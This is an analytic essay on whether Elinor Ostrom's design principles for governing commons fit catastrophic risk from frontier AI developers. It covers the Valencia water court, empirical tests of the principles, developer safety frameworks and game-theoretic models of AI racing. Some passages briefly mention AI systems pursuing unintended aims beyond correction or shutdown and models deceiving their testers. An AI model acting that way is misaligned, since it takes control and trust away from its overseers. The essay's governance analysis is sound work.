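# Do Ostrom's principles for governing commons fit catastrophic risk from frontier AI?

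## What did Ostrom find, and why apply it to frontier AI?

A commons was once the land where a village grazed its animals. Social scientists now use the word for almost anything that many people share and nobody can easily fence off, from fishing grounds to the atmosphere, and they study how people avoid ruining what they share. Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), an American political scientist, spent much of her career on that question and received the Nobel prize in economics in 2009 for her work. Her evidence came from fishers, farmers and forest villagers, and it is far from obvious that it holds any lesson for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The comparison is still worth making because those companies also share a danger, and no single government has authority over all of them.

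### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

The modern debate starts with the biologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes herders sharing a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it, but everyone shares the damage to the grass. Suppose there are N herders, and an extra animal brings its owner a gain of b and does damage of c to the group's grazing. The owner bears only c/N of that damage, so adding the animal is in the owner's interest whenever b is larger than c/N, even if c is larger than b and the group as a whole loses. With a hundred herders, an animal that brings its owner one unit is worth adding as long as the total damage is less than a hundred units. Every herder has the same incentive, so together they ruin the pasture even though each acts rationally.

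Hardin's main subject was population growth, and his remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". He had no faith in appeals to conscience. He pointed out that a society prevents bank robbery by making arrangements that keep the bank from becoming a commons, rather than by relying on the robber's sense of responsibility. Many readers concluded that only private ownership or state control could save a shared resource from ruin.

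Ostrom disputed the assumption that the herders cannot change their situation. In *Beyond Markets and States*, the published form of her Nobel lecture, Ostrom (2010) observed that economists had modelled resource users on the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police keep two suspects apart so that they cannot talk. Fishers and farmers are neighbours, so they can talk, bargain, watch each other and make rules. Whether they manage to do so is an empirical question.

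Ostrom and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies for usable information and ended with 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Thirty-three of the fishing groups had rules, mostly informal, about who could fish where and how. The other eleven had no organisation at all. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. Another 12, run by government agencies, did worse. The size of the gap is unclear because the lecture gives the agencies' success rate as 40 percent but counts seven good performers, which would make it 58 percent.

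Some of the cases did end as Hardin predicted. Ostrom accepted that his prediction does rather well where users do not know one another, cannot communicate and so cannot build agreements. *Elinor Ostrom did not solve the Tragedy of the Commons*, a blog post from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the same point, that social pressure and mutual agreement can sometimes work, depending on time and place. That is a fair reading of her claim.

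The answer depends partly on what kind of good people share. Economists had long divided goods into private and public. Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent instead classified them by two properties that vary by degree. Excludability is how easy it is to keep people from using a good. Subtractability is how much one person's use reduces what is left for others.

| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves others as much as before |
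|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, groundwater, irrigation systems | Public goods: peace, national defence, weather forecasts |
| Easy to keep people out | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs |

A common-pool resource is therefore hard to protect, because outsiders can get at it and whatever they take is gone. Ostrom called the people who take units of such a resource (fish, logs, hours of water) its appropriators. Using a public good doesn't deplete it, but everyone is tempted to let somebody else pay for it. Ostrom's design principles come from the study of common-pool resources, so their usefulness for AI depends a good deal on whether they also suit other kinds of problems.

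### Eight principles, with Valencia as the example

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that worked. The case studies contained 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take, when and where, but none was reliably associated with success across places. She then asked more generally what the lasting systems had in common that the failed ones lacked. Ostrom (1990) described eight such regularities in *Governing the Commons* and called them design principles. The name is slightly misleading, since she did not think the farmers and fishers had such principles in mind when they made their rules.

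One of the book's cases illustrates all eight principles. Around the city of Valencia, on Spain's Mediterranean coast, thousands of small farmers water an irrigated plain, the huerta, from canals that draw on the river Turia. Rain is unreliable, and every farmer upstream can take water that somebody downstream is waiting for. Farmers had already irrigated the plain for centuries when, in 1435, a group of 84 irrigators from two of the canals met in a monastery to agree on written rules.

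1. *Clear boundaries*, around both the resource and the group with a right to use it. In Valencia the right to water goes with particular plots of land inside an old perimeter. A farmer cannot sell the water and keep the land.

2. *Rules that fit local conditions, and costs in proportion to benefits.* Farmers take water in turn along the canal. In ordinary times each takes what the crops need when the turn comes; in a drought the canal's officers ration it and put the crops in most danger first. The more land a farmer waters, the more that farmer pays towards the upkeep of the canal.

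3. *Collective choice*: most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. The irrigators of a canal meet in assembly and elect the officer who runs it, the syndic, who must farm there too.

4. *Monitoring*, by people who are users themselves or answer to the users. Each canal employs guards, known as ditch-riders. The farmers do much of the watching for nothing, because whoever is next in line is standing by the ditch waiting for a neighbour to finish.

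5. *Graduated sanctions*, which start low and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence. Someone who takes water out of turn usually pays a modest fine, small enough not to make an enemy of a farmer who has slipped once.

6. *Quick, cheap, local ways to settle disputes.* Every Thursday at noon the syndics sit as a water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, outside the west door of Valencia's cathedral. They hear the parties without lawyers and give judgment on the spot.

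7. *Recognition of the right to organise*: outside governments do not challenge the users' authority to make their own rules. Medieval kings confirmed the irrigators' customs, and Spanish law still recognises the court.

8. *Nested enterprises*, for resources that belong to a larger system. Neighbours on a side ditch sort out their own turns, the canal community runs the canal, and the court brings together the canals that depend on the same river.

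*Water as a Collective Responsibility* (2024) records that in 2009 UNESCO added the court and a similar council in Murcia to its lists of intangible heritage. This fame may have made accounts of the court too favourable. Ostrom made little use of what Spanish scholars had written about the huertas, and some of them find her picture idealised. In *Las huertas valencianas*, Peris-Albentosa (2015) called for updating her account and the two older ones by Maass and Glick. Even if her account is accurate, she picked the system because it had lasted, so it can illustrate the principles but not test them.

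### What happened when others tested them

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, scored 91 studies relevant to the principles from one (highly unsupportive) to five (highly supportive). The average was 3.73, a little short of "moderately supportive". The nine purely theoretical studies had a median of two, while those with field evidence scored much higher, so a good share of the scepticism came from purely theoretical work.

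They also drew 77 separate cases from the detailed studies and checked whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource well. Three of the principles combined two conditions each, so they split them, which brought the total to eleven. They separated the boundaries of the group from those of the resource, fit with local conditions from fairness of costs, and the presence of monitors from their accountability to users. All eleven principles were associated with success, some more strongly than others. For nested enterprises, supporting cases outnumbered contrary ones by only two to one, and the link with success just missed the usual threshold of statistical significance.

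The figures on monitoring are the most striking. Among the cases with enough information, 27 of 29 successful communities had monitors who were users or answered to them, against one of nine failures. Merely having monitors separated the two groups far less well, since ten of 28 failures had those. It seems to matter more whom the guard answers to than whether there is a guard. (At the end of their paper Cox and colleagues proposed another split, between watching the users and watching the resource, and Ostrom adopted that version in her lecture. The later tests kept the first one.)

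Examining the principles one at a time doesn't show whether they work separately or only together. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases: 25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries. They used a stricter standard for success, which required no ecological deterioration and no serious conflict or distrust among users. The 39 communities that met it had on average 8.7 of the eleven principles, while the failures had 4.3.

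The team then applied qualitative comparative analysis, a method that treats each case as a set of yes-or-no conditions and uses Boolean logic to find the smallest combinations associated with an outcome. No principle was enough alone. In the 27 cases with complete information, four combinations led to success, and they typically included about nine principles. The second of Ostrom's eight principles, rules that fit the place and contributions that match benefits, distinguished successes most consistently, followed by graduated sanctions. The importance of other principles varied with the resource. Clear membership mattered most for resources that move around, such as tuna, and monitoring mattered most for those that stay in place, such as a forest or the water in a canal.

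This paper's text and one of its tables disagree. According to the text, every case with ten or eleven principles succeeded, but for cases with "more than 9" principles, the table gives success rates of 100 percent for fisheries, 86 for irrigation and 83 for forestry. A companion paper, *An iterative approach to case study analysis* (Barnett, Baggio and colleagues, 2016), nearly resolves the discrepancy. It re-examined every failure with eight or more principles. Of the five, two irrigation systems and two forests had nine principles each, and another irrigation system had eight. None had more than nine, so the text is right. The table's row most probably means nine *or more*, since two failures among 14 irrigation systems gives 86 percent, and two among 12 forests gives 83.

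Some communities failed even though they had nine of the principles, nearly the full set. The Yuracaré of Bolivia had long managed their fruit trees and game carefully. But when buyers arrived for mahogany, which the Yuracaré regarded as surplus, families cut too much of it and damaged the forest. In two districts of southern Spain, Sol y Arena and Sol y Poniente, farmers adopted efficient drip irrigation and then watered so much more land that total water use rose. They drilled deeper wells as the water table fell, and the irrigation community had no good way to monitor the groundwater. Villagers in Ranvahi, in India, patrolled their forest day and night against outsiders but did not punish their own members, partly because a charity working there feared that penalties would harm relations. A count of principles misses two problems that Barnett and colleagues identified: one missing condition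 can undo the others, and rules that once fitted can stop fitting when markets or technology change.

### Doubts about the evidence

All these tests rest on case studies that other people wrote for other purposes. Anthropologists and economists did not choose their villages at random, and communities whose fisheries collapsed before anyone studied them are missing from the literature. In *Challenges and opportunities in coding the commons*, Ratajczyk, Brady and colleagues (2016) warned of unrepresentative sampling and confirmation bias in work like their own. Reusing the same cases does not help. The 2016 results come from a second, more careful reading of evidence that Cox and colleagues had already read.

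The results also depend on how coders read the cases. A coder reads a long narrative about, say, a Nepalese forest and answers eleven questions with yes, no or don't know. The 2016 team generally gave each case to three coders, who then argued out their differences. Ratajczyk and colleagues measured how often the coders had agreed before those discussions. Many of the scores were above 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually ask for at least 0.70. Agreement was lowest on nested enterprises. It was also low between the 2016 team and Cox's team on the same cases.

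Data were often missing. Whether a community used graduated sanctions was unknown in 30 percent of the 69 cases and in 60 percent of the fisheries. A gap may mean that the community had no such penalties, or that the visiting researcher never asked. Baggio and colleagues reran their analysis twice, once counting every gap as an absence and once as a presence, and found that the specific combinations of principles linked to success were not very stable. The broader finding, that communities with more of the principles tended to be more successful, held up better.

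Even success is hard to define. Barnett, Partelow and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Success in the Commons*, reviewed 45 syntheses of this sort and found that most measured success on only one dimension, often the resource's productivity or biodiversity. They cite an oyster cooperative in Connemara, in the west of Ireland, which both coding teams had marked as a failure because it never rebuilt the native oyster stock. But the fishers also wanted, without saying so openly, to keep fish farms off their fishing grounds, and they succeeded.

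The most serious doubt, to my mind as to many critics', would be about cause.

Successful groups tend to have more of the principles in place, but their success may be a cause of this as well as a result. People with a healthy resource and good relations may simply find it easier to hold assemblies and elect officers. Failure can also prompt new rules. Cox and colleagues report a statistical study of 95 village forests in India, by Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre, in which the forests with guards were in worse condition than those without. This is because villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Other groups need hardly any rules because the resource is plentiful. Before the 1990s, the Huaorani of Ecuador hunted and gathered only for their own needs, and the coders had to count them as a success with very few principles. The principles may still do good, but adding one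 to a failing system may not rescue it.

Another concern is whether the principles apply to larger systems. Cox and colleagues thought it plausible that several would, but had no data on this. The social scientist Paul Stern has since adapted the principles for global commons.

Ostrom herself warned in her lecture that "one size fits all" policies are not effective and that rules have to suit the particular setting. Cox and colleagues recommended reading the principles as probabilities, and Baggio and colleagues recommended using them as a first diagnostic tool. The evidence roughly supports these views. The principles are a list of things to check, better supported than most such lists, but they don't specify how to design an institution.

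### Why anyone would try this on AI

A frontier developer is a company or other organization that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the field. Elon Musk's xAI and several Chinese developers are trying to catch up, and the best Chinese models are some months behind.

People fear two kinds of catastrophe from such systems. Someone might use a model to design a pathogen, or to break into the computers that run power grids and banks. Or a system might pursue aims its makers never intended, and be too capable for anyone to correct or shut down. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control. Informed people disagree widely about how large that chance is.

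Developers have responded with their own safety frameworks, which are published policies that name the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A typical framework sets a threshold, such as a model being able to give real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. The company tests new models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company promises to add safeguards, such as tighter security against theft or filters on the model's answers, or to hold the model back. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. The company that writes the framework generally also runs the tests, judges the results and revises the text.

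This is a kind of self-governance, which makes Ostrom's work relevant. The people closest to the danger are writing the rules, as the irrigators did in 1435, and they know things about it that officials do not. Hardin's two solutions, private ownership and government control, look limited here. Private ownership does not contain a harm that spreads far beyond the owner's premises, and no government has authority over both American and Chinese developers. If some groups have found another solution, it makes sense to ask what conditions made it possible and whether frontier developers have them or could create them.

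But frontier AI differs greatly from Valencia. The huerta has thousands of smallholders, none of whom could ruin the river alone or ignore the court. A handful of very rich companies dominate frontier AI, and powerful states take a close interest in them. Having so few companies may make it easier to reach an agreement, but it also makes a single defector matter enormously, and it is hard to say who would enforce a fine. Billions of people are affected outsiders, who would suffer in a catastrophe but have no part in making the developers' rules.

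A farmer can also see whether the neighbour's sluice is open, but nobody can tell what an AI model can do by looking at it. Its developer finds out by testing, the tests can miss things, and much of the work happens inside the company before the public hears of the model. The Spanish farmers with deep wells had a mild version of this problem and failed to solve it, even with nine principles in place.

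Finally, Valencia's irrigators had centuries of small mistakes to learn from. A dry field showed within weeks that a rule had failed, and the assembly could fix it before the next season. The AI catastrophes that worry people most are tail events, very rare outcomes so severe that they dominate the expected harm. In an invented example, an accident that kills a billion people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The expected toll is a million deaths a year, yet almost every year passes without an accident, and a decade without one is almost as likely if the industry is unsafe as if it is safe.

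## Is catastrophic AI risk a commons problem at all?

Catastrophic AI risk is not a commons problem in the strict sense. A developer that trains a dangerous model takes nothing from a shared supply, and one person's exposure to a catastrophe doesn't reduce anyone else's. But the problem can plausibly be described in four ways (as a common-pool resource, a public good, a shared bad or a race), and the choice affects how much of Ostrom's work applies. The table applies the Ostroms' two tests to each description. The public good has two rows because safety knowledge and safety itself get different results.

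| What is at stake | Can anyone keep others out? | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limited amount of tolerable risk | Only by enforcing the limit | Yes, once someone has set a limit | Common-pool resource, by decree |
| Safety knowledge | Yes, until its owner publishes it | No | Toll good, then public good |
| Safety from catastrophe | No | No | Public good |
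| Catastrophe | No, and nobody can opt out | No | Shared bad |
| The lead in a race | Yes | Yes, since only one developer can be first | Private good |

### Common-pool resources in AI

Much recent writing that applies Ostrom to AI is about the ingredients of AI systems. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws up a grid of five shared resources (data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy) against functions taken from Ostrom's eight principles. Existing institutions fill parts of the grid. Members of a data cooperative, for instance, own and manage the data they pool, and the European programme EuroHPC gives wide access to publicly funded supercomputers.

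Computing time is clearly subtractable, since an hour that one team uses is unavailable to the others. Data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are less obvious cases, because copying them leaves the original intact. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Following Charlotte Hess and Ostrom, Garrido-Merchán argues that somebody still has to curate, document and host data and weights, and that this labour is scarce even if the content is not.

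That is a reasonable extension of Ostrom's work, but it addresses a different problem. These institutions exist largely to give more people access to AI, whereas someone who fears that a model could help design a pathogen may want fewer people to have its weights. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies the principles to a third problem, which is what rules a firm should use to keep its AI agents working towards its goals.

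Catastrophic risk itself is a commons like a fishery only if we treat the risk a society will tolerate as the shared stock. Suppose a society will accept at most a 1 percent chance of AI catastrophe a year. A developer whose work carries a 0.6 percent annual risk then leaves about 0.4 percent for everyone else.

Risk managers already think this way about single companies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a developer's risk tolerance as a budget to "spend" on different capabilities, so a company concentrating on coding might assign more of it to the risk of cyberattacks. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, divides a budget among the datasets, hardware and models that make up one system. Neither budget covers a company's rivals. A shared budget would require somebody to set a total, divide it among the companies and stop each one from exceeding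 its share.

And here the comparison with fish breaks down. When boats take too many cod, the nets come up empty, which enforces a limit of sorts. A developer that overspends the risk budget leaves the next one physically free to take just as much. The scarcity exists only after an institution has created it, while Ostrom's farmers were short of water first and built institutions because of it. (An industry's reputation is a better candidate for a common pool, since one company's accident can use up trust that all of them rely on.)

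### Safety as a public good, catastrophe as a shared bad

The description of AI safety as a public good has the most official support. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) traces it through several international statements. One came from a meeting of Chinese and Western AI scientists in Venice in September 2024, which Gardels covered in the Noema article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The statements define the good differently. The Venice scientists meant safety protocols and ways of verifying them. Another group, in the Manhattan Declaration, meant scientific understanding of AI, and a United Nations advisory body added institutions and infrastructure.

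Knowledge about AI safety is a different kind of good from safety itself. Any number of developers can use a method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its testers at the same time, but its inventor can also keep it secret. The absence of an AI catastrophe is a public good in the full sense, since everyone on Earth enjoys it and nobody can withhold it from those who didn't contribute. Companies would therefore supply too little safety, because a developer bears the whole cost of an extra month of testing while most of the benefit goes to other people.

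Blomquist and colleagues see drawbacks in the framing. Companies may invest less in safety research if everyone expects them to give the results away. Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes models stronger. A better understanding of a model's inner workings can help with both, so governments may not want to share it with rivals. And if safety is everybody's responsibility, the leading developers may feel less responsible for it.

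Describing catastrophe as a shared bad deals with that last objection. The situation is largely the same as when safety is described as a public good, but the responsibility falls on different people. Everyone who enjoys a public good ought to contribute to it, whereas with a shared bad such as factory smoke, we look first to whoever produces it. The choice of description therefore determines whether the group that needs rules under Ostrom's principles is all of humanity or a handful of companies and the states that host them.

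The smoke comparison is also flawed, because a factory owner can live upwind and avoid the smoke. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that the usual worry about harm that companies impose on outsiders takes a distinct form when the loss is catastrophic and correlated across the actors. A developer that causes a catastrophe may well be among its victims, which gives it a reason for caution that most polluters lack. But the same paper cites research by Growiec and Prettner in which rising existential risk makes individuals more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing it.

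### Similar incentives despite a different good

None of this rules out borrowing from Ostrom. In *Governing the invisible commons*, Epstein, Pérez and colleagues (2014) applied commons theory to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, while acknowledging that neither the ozone layer nor the pollution is a common-pool resource. They argue that a manufacturer that releases a harmful gas has similar incentives to Hardin's herder and to a citizen who leaves others to pay for a public good. All three choices resemble a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by defecting but all end up worse off if everyone defects. Institutions that help people cooperate in one of these situations might therefore help in another.

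The argument gives a reason to try the principles on a new kind of problem, but "might" is the right word because the evidence comes from a single treaty. That case lacked two familiar features of successful commons, clear resource boundaries and graduated sanctions.

It also assumes that the incentives do match. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, offers a checklist for this, with five conditions for what the paper calls a structural tragedy:

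1. There are several independent actors, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Every actor would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
5. Obstacles such as the lack of a central authority, or of any means of verification, make an agreement hard to enforce.

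If the third and fourth conditions both hold, the only equilibrium of a single round is for every actor to defect, even though they would all prefer universal restraint. An equilibrium here is an outcome from which no actor gains by changing course alone. When the actors are identical, both conditions are also necessary for this result. The fifth condition isn't used in the proof, but it matters for whether the bad outcome lasts when the actors meet repeatedly.

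Dasdan's table of cases includes Hardin's pasture, public goods and AI, which fits what Epstein and colleagues claim. But for AI, Dasdan describes the third condition as "argued, not derived". The argument is that a developer that presses on while its rivals hold back may capture the whole market, and one that holds back while they press on may never catch up. The fourth condition is also open to doubt, because a developer that expects to win, and to keep control of what it builds, may prefer the race. Dasdan answers that a winner cannot escape a catastrophe, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that a lead may not last. Dasdan concedes that this answer works only if catastrophe is likely enough to outweigh the prize and developers take that risk into account.

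The paper also scores each case on a "Tragedy Index". AI gets 3,981, climate change and nuclear rivalry 1,000 each, and an ordinary commons 100. These scores come from Dasdan's own grades, converted into powers of ten, so the index is better read as a summary of Dasdan's opinions than as a measurement. For example, AI gets a high grade for the number of actors because Dasdan counts deployers and states along with the frontier developers. Counting only the developers, and giving them the rubric's low grade for a few actors with stable identities, would reduce AI's score to about 1,600.

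In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published in Just Security, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman uses "tragedy" in another sense, to mean a mismatch between those with the power to regulate AI and those with an interest in doing so. Chesterman names the failure of global collective action as one of three causes, alongside the shift of power to companies and governments' fear of driving innovation elsewhere.

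### The race for a prize

Frontier developers compete for a prize for being first, whereas the herders on Hardin's pasture get no prize for having the most animals. Many writers treat this race as the central problem. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists it as one of four sources of catastrophe, along with malicious use, failings inside organisations and rogue AIs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence involves putting risk reduction second to arriving first.

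*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to separate the danger that comes from the race from the danger that comes from sharing the harm. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. They start with a system that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three. Each lab therefore considers only its own losses from the hazard it adds, and moving faster also improves its chance of winning the prize.

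In Gan's model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4 percent. When Gan removes the contest for the prize but keeps the shared hazard, over 90 percent of that gap in risk disappears. But the share due to the contest depends on whether Gan removes it before or after the hazard. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25 percent.

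These figures come from a scenario and do not estimate real risks. Gan also set the labs' sensitivity to the contest at whatever level would make them race as fast as the scenario assumed, so any speed that the other forces don't explain is attributed to the contest. The distinction between the commons problem and the contest still matters for Ostrom's principles, because an institution that made every developer bear the full harm it risks would solve the commons problem but leave developers with a prize to race for.

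Surprisingly, the labs in the model would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, because none could get ahead. Publication turns the private good in the last row of the table into something close to a public one. But the model covers only catastrophe from loss of control, not from deliberate misuse, which publication could make easier. Gan also notes that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals.

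Older models give further reason not to assume a dilemma. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), teams choose between safe development and faster, unsafe development, and tend to copy whichever does well. If the unsafe route is one and a half times as fast, the formulas give a dilemma only when the risk of disaster or a personal setback is between about 33 and 78 percent. Below that range, the unsafe route is better for the group too, and above it, teams settle on safety without outside pressure. *To regulate or not* (2019) compared disasters that hurt only the unsafe team with disasters that also hurt its safe rivals, and found little difference. The unsafe team loses the same amount either way, and its rivals' losses don't affect its decision.

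### How five developers' risks combine

How much one careful developer can achieve depends on how everyone's efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three patterns in 1983, and Scott Barrett later applied similar ones to global problems. Sometimes contributions add up, as with cuts in greenhouse gases. Sometimes the outcome depends on the weakest effort, as with a dike that is only as good as its lowest stretch. Sometimes it depends only on the best effort, as with deflecting an asteroid, which takes just one successful mission. Blomquist and colleagues find all three patterns in AI safety. Common standards need many contributors, unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone, and a breakthrough in verifying software would need to happen only once.

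An invented example shows how this works for catastrophic risk. Five developers each run an independent 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that all five get through the year safely is 0.99⁵, or 95.1 percent, so the joint risk is 4.9 percent. If one developer cuts corners and its risk rises to 5 percent, the joint risk becomes 1 − 0.95 × 0.99⁴, or 8.7 percent. Suppose the other four respond by cutting their own risks tenfold, to 0.1 percent each. The joint risk falls to 5.4 percent, still above the original 4.9 percent.

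When risks are small and independent, the joint risk is close to their sum, so each developer's effort lowers the total, and the four careful developers did remove more than three percentage points. But they cannot bring the total below the careless developer's 5 percent, so the more they improve, the more the problem looks like a weakest link. The same limit applies to a best effort by one team. Suppose a team invents a method that cuts any developer's risk to a tenth. If all five developers had adopted it when the joint risk was 8.7 percent, the joint risk would have fallen to 0.9 percent. If everyone but the careless developer had adopted it, the joint risk would again have been 5.4 percent. Most of the method's value therefore depends on the developer least inclined to use it.

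The careless developer can gain from a risk that leaves the world worse off, because it bears only part of the loss. Let b be its gain from the extra risk, L the total loss in a catastrophe, s the share of that loss it would bear, and Δ the rise in joint risk. If the developer simply weighs expected gains against expected losses, it takes the risk whenever b is larger than s × Δ × L. The world as a whole comes out ahead only if b is larger than Δ × L. In the example, Δ is about 0.038. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the developer would bear 1 percent of that, the risk is worth taking for the developer at any gain above about $3.8 billion a year, although the expected damage is $384 billion.

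This is Hardin's condition with s in place of 1/N and an expected loss in place of damage to the pasture. But the herders together bear all the damage, so an agreement that is good for them is also good for the pasture. Five developers that each bear 1 percent of the loss bear only 5 percent together. Even a perfect agreement among them would allow the extra risk for any gain above $19 billion, because the other 95 percent of the loss falls on outsiders. Gan's common rule has the same limitation, since it counts only what the labs stand to lose.

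The risks may also not be independent, because developers use similar methods and could share a blind spot. In the extreme case, a single hidden flaw accounts for all the risk, and the joint risk equals the largest individual risk, 5 percent instead of 8.7. The developers are then in a true weakest-link game, where extra care by the four careful ones would not reduce the joint risk until the fifth improved. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) describes the best reply in such a game as matching the lowest effort among the others. Developers may therefore all settle at a high or a low level of care, depending on what they expect of each other.

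Whether developers' risks add up can change the kind of game they are playing. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 meeting on whether to let AI systems design their own successors, where some participants rejected the framing of that choice as a prisoner's dilemma. If two developers have small, independent risks, going ahead adds about the same danger whatever the rival does, so a developer that finds the gamble worthwhile will take it either way. If the same hidden flaw determines whether either developer causes a catastrophe, going first adds danger, but going ahead after an equally risky rival adds none. Each may then prefer to wait as long as the other waits. This is a stag hunt, and it is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because the players need reassurance that the others will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a player who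 is sure of that would defect.

### No stock to watch and no harvest to ration

Similar incentives only partly explain why Ostrom's cases worked. Her communities also relied on physical facts about water, fish and trees that have no counterpart in frontier AI.

Irrigators can see the river fall, but nobody can directly observe the level of catastrophic AI risk, and years without a catastrophe are poor evidence of how high it is. In the example, the chance of ten such years in a row is about 60 percent if each of the five developers runs a 1 percent annual risk, and still about 40 percent if one of them runs a 5 percent risk every year.

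A canal's officers can also ration water by the turn, but risk has no unit that anyone could share out, so regulators would need a substitute. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances for the arithmetic operations that companies' models carry out in serving users. This unit suits the proposal's aims of efficiency and sustainability, but it is a poor measure of danger, because translating a menu and helping to design a virus may take the same number of operations.

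Test results come closer. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example in which a score of 60 percent on a test of hacking skill triggers a requirement for stronger security, intended to keep the yearly risk of serious economic damage under 1 percent. A company can measure the score, but linking it to the 1 percent figure takes risk models and expert judgment, and rivals with money at stake will argue about that link.

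The loss of monitoring that happens without anyone arranging it may matter as much. Valencia's farmers watch the irrigation ditch to protect their own turns at the water, but when an AI developer takes a larger risk, its rivals don't lose anything they would notice. Developers do watch each other closely, but mostly to see who is ahead, and what they see may make them hurry.

Some features of AI risk may make cooperation easier. Safety does not run out, so nobody has to compete for shares of it. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may also mobilise more readily against a shared bad than over a shared resource, because they care more about losses than gains. The countries that negotiated over the ozone layer also faced an invisible problem, but they could rank every chemical by a single number, its ozone-depletion potential, and start with the worst. AI developers and regulators have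 no such number for the danger of a model.

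## Do the principles hold for global problems?

An AI catastrophe could reach every country, whereas most of Ostrom's evidence comes from communities small enough to share a valley or a bay. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues gave six reasons in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999) why global commons would be especially hard to govern. They involve too many people (six billion at the time), and those people have too little culture in common. Global problems affect one another, as climate change and species loss do. Change keeps speeding up, so past lessons go out of date. A treaty binds only the governments that agree to it, which lets each hold out for special privileges. The sixth reason is that there is only one globe to experiment with.

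Having many separate local commons reduces the risk of losing them all. Suppose ten valleys each make their own forest rules, and each has a one-in-ten chance of ruining its forest. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten forests is one in ten billion, and the valleys that keep their forests can learn from the others' mistakes. If one set of rules governs the atmosphere and carries the same risk, the chance of ruining the whole atmosphere is one in ten.

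Michael McGinnis and Ostrom, in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, gave three reasons for applying the local findings to international cooperation. Many local and global problems are alike in substance. They also share an underlying logic, so the principles behind successful cooperation should be similar too. And a global regime that destroys the conditions for local cooperation is unlikely to last. Epstein and colleagues rely on the same shared logic when they liken a maker of ozone-destroying chemicals to Hardin's herder. But a shared logic only means that similar agreements would help, and six billion people may still be unable to reach one.

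### What changes between a fishery and the atmosphere

*Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) compared the places Ostrom studied with global resources such as the climate and the oceans, and found that they differed in six features.

| Feature | Local commons | Global commons |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Tens to thousands of square kilometres | The planet, or much of it |
| Number of users | Tens to a few thousand | Millions to billions |
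| Awareness of the damage | Users take the resource on purpose and live off it | Damage is a by-product of travel, manufacturing and so on |
| Who gains and who loses | Mostly the same people | Often people on different continents or in different generations |
| Culture and institutions | Largely shared | Every culture and political system |
| Learning from experience | Feasible, because the resource recovers within a generation and behaves predictably enough | Limited, because recovery is slow or impossible, the science is hard and the system itself is changing |

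The split between winners and losers probably weakens self-governance the most. Like the five developers in the earlier example, companies that burn coal could reach a good agreement among themselves and leave most of the harm to others. Stern added that large companies can often avoid even their own share of the damage by moving to another country, resource or line of business. They may also fight the evidence. Stern gives the example of some American coal and oil interests, which helped stir up opposition to climate science in order to block limits on emissions.

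### Stern's revised list

Stern judged only one of Ostrom's eight principles, clear boundaries, to be inapplicable. Nobody can draw a useful line around ocean acidification or the world oil market, although national borders can still define who enforces an agreement. Stern rated the principle that rules should fit local conditions "possibly" applicable, because the planet has too many conditions to specify and no sovereign to enforce rules everywhere. A single condition can still shape a rule. For example, because the effects of carbon dioxide are irreversible on human timescales, some experts would rather give each country a budget for its total emissions over, say, 40 years than a target for one future year.

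Stern answered "yes" for the other six principles but listed difficulties with each. Billions of people cannot all help write the rules, so Stern asked for meaningful participation by the range of people with an interest in the outcome. Penalties and dispute settlement have to work between parties who live under different legal systems, and sometimes in different centuries. The right to organise may achieve little where local users lack the knowledge or money to act, so higher authorities should supply both. Autonomy can also backfire if users can push their costs onto everyone else, so Stern thought it might be necessary to restrict it in some respects.

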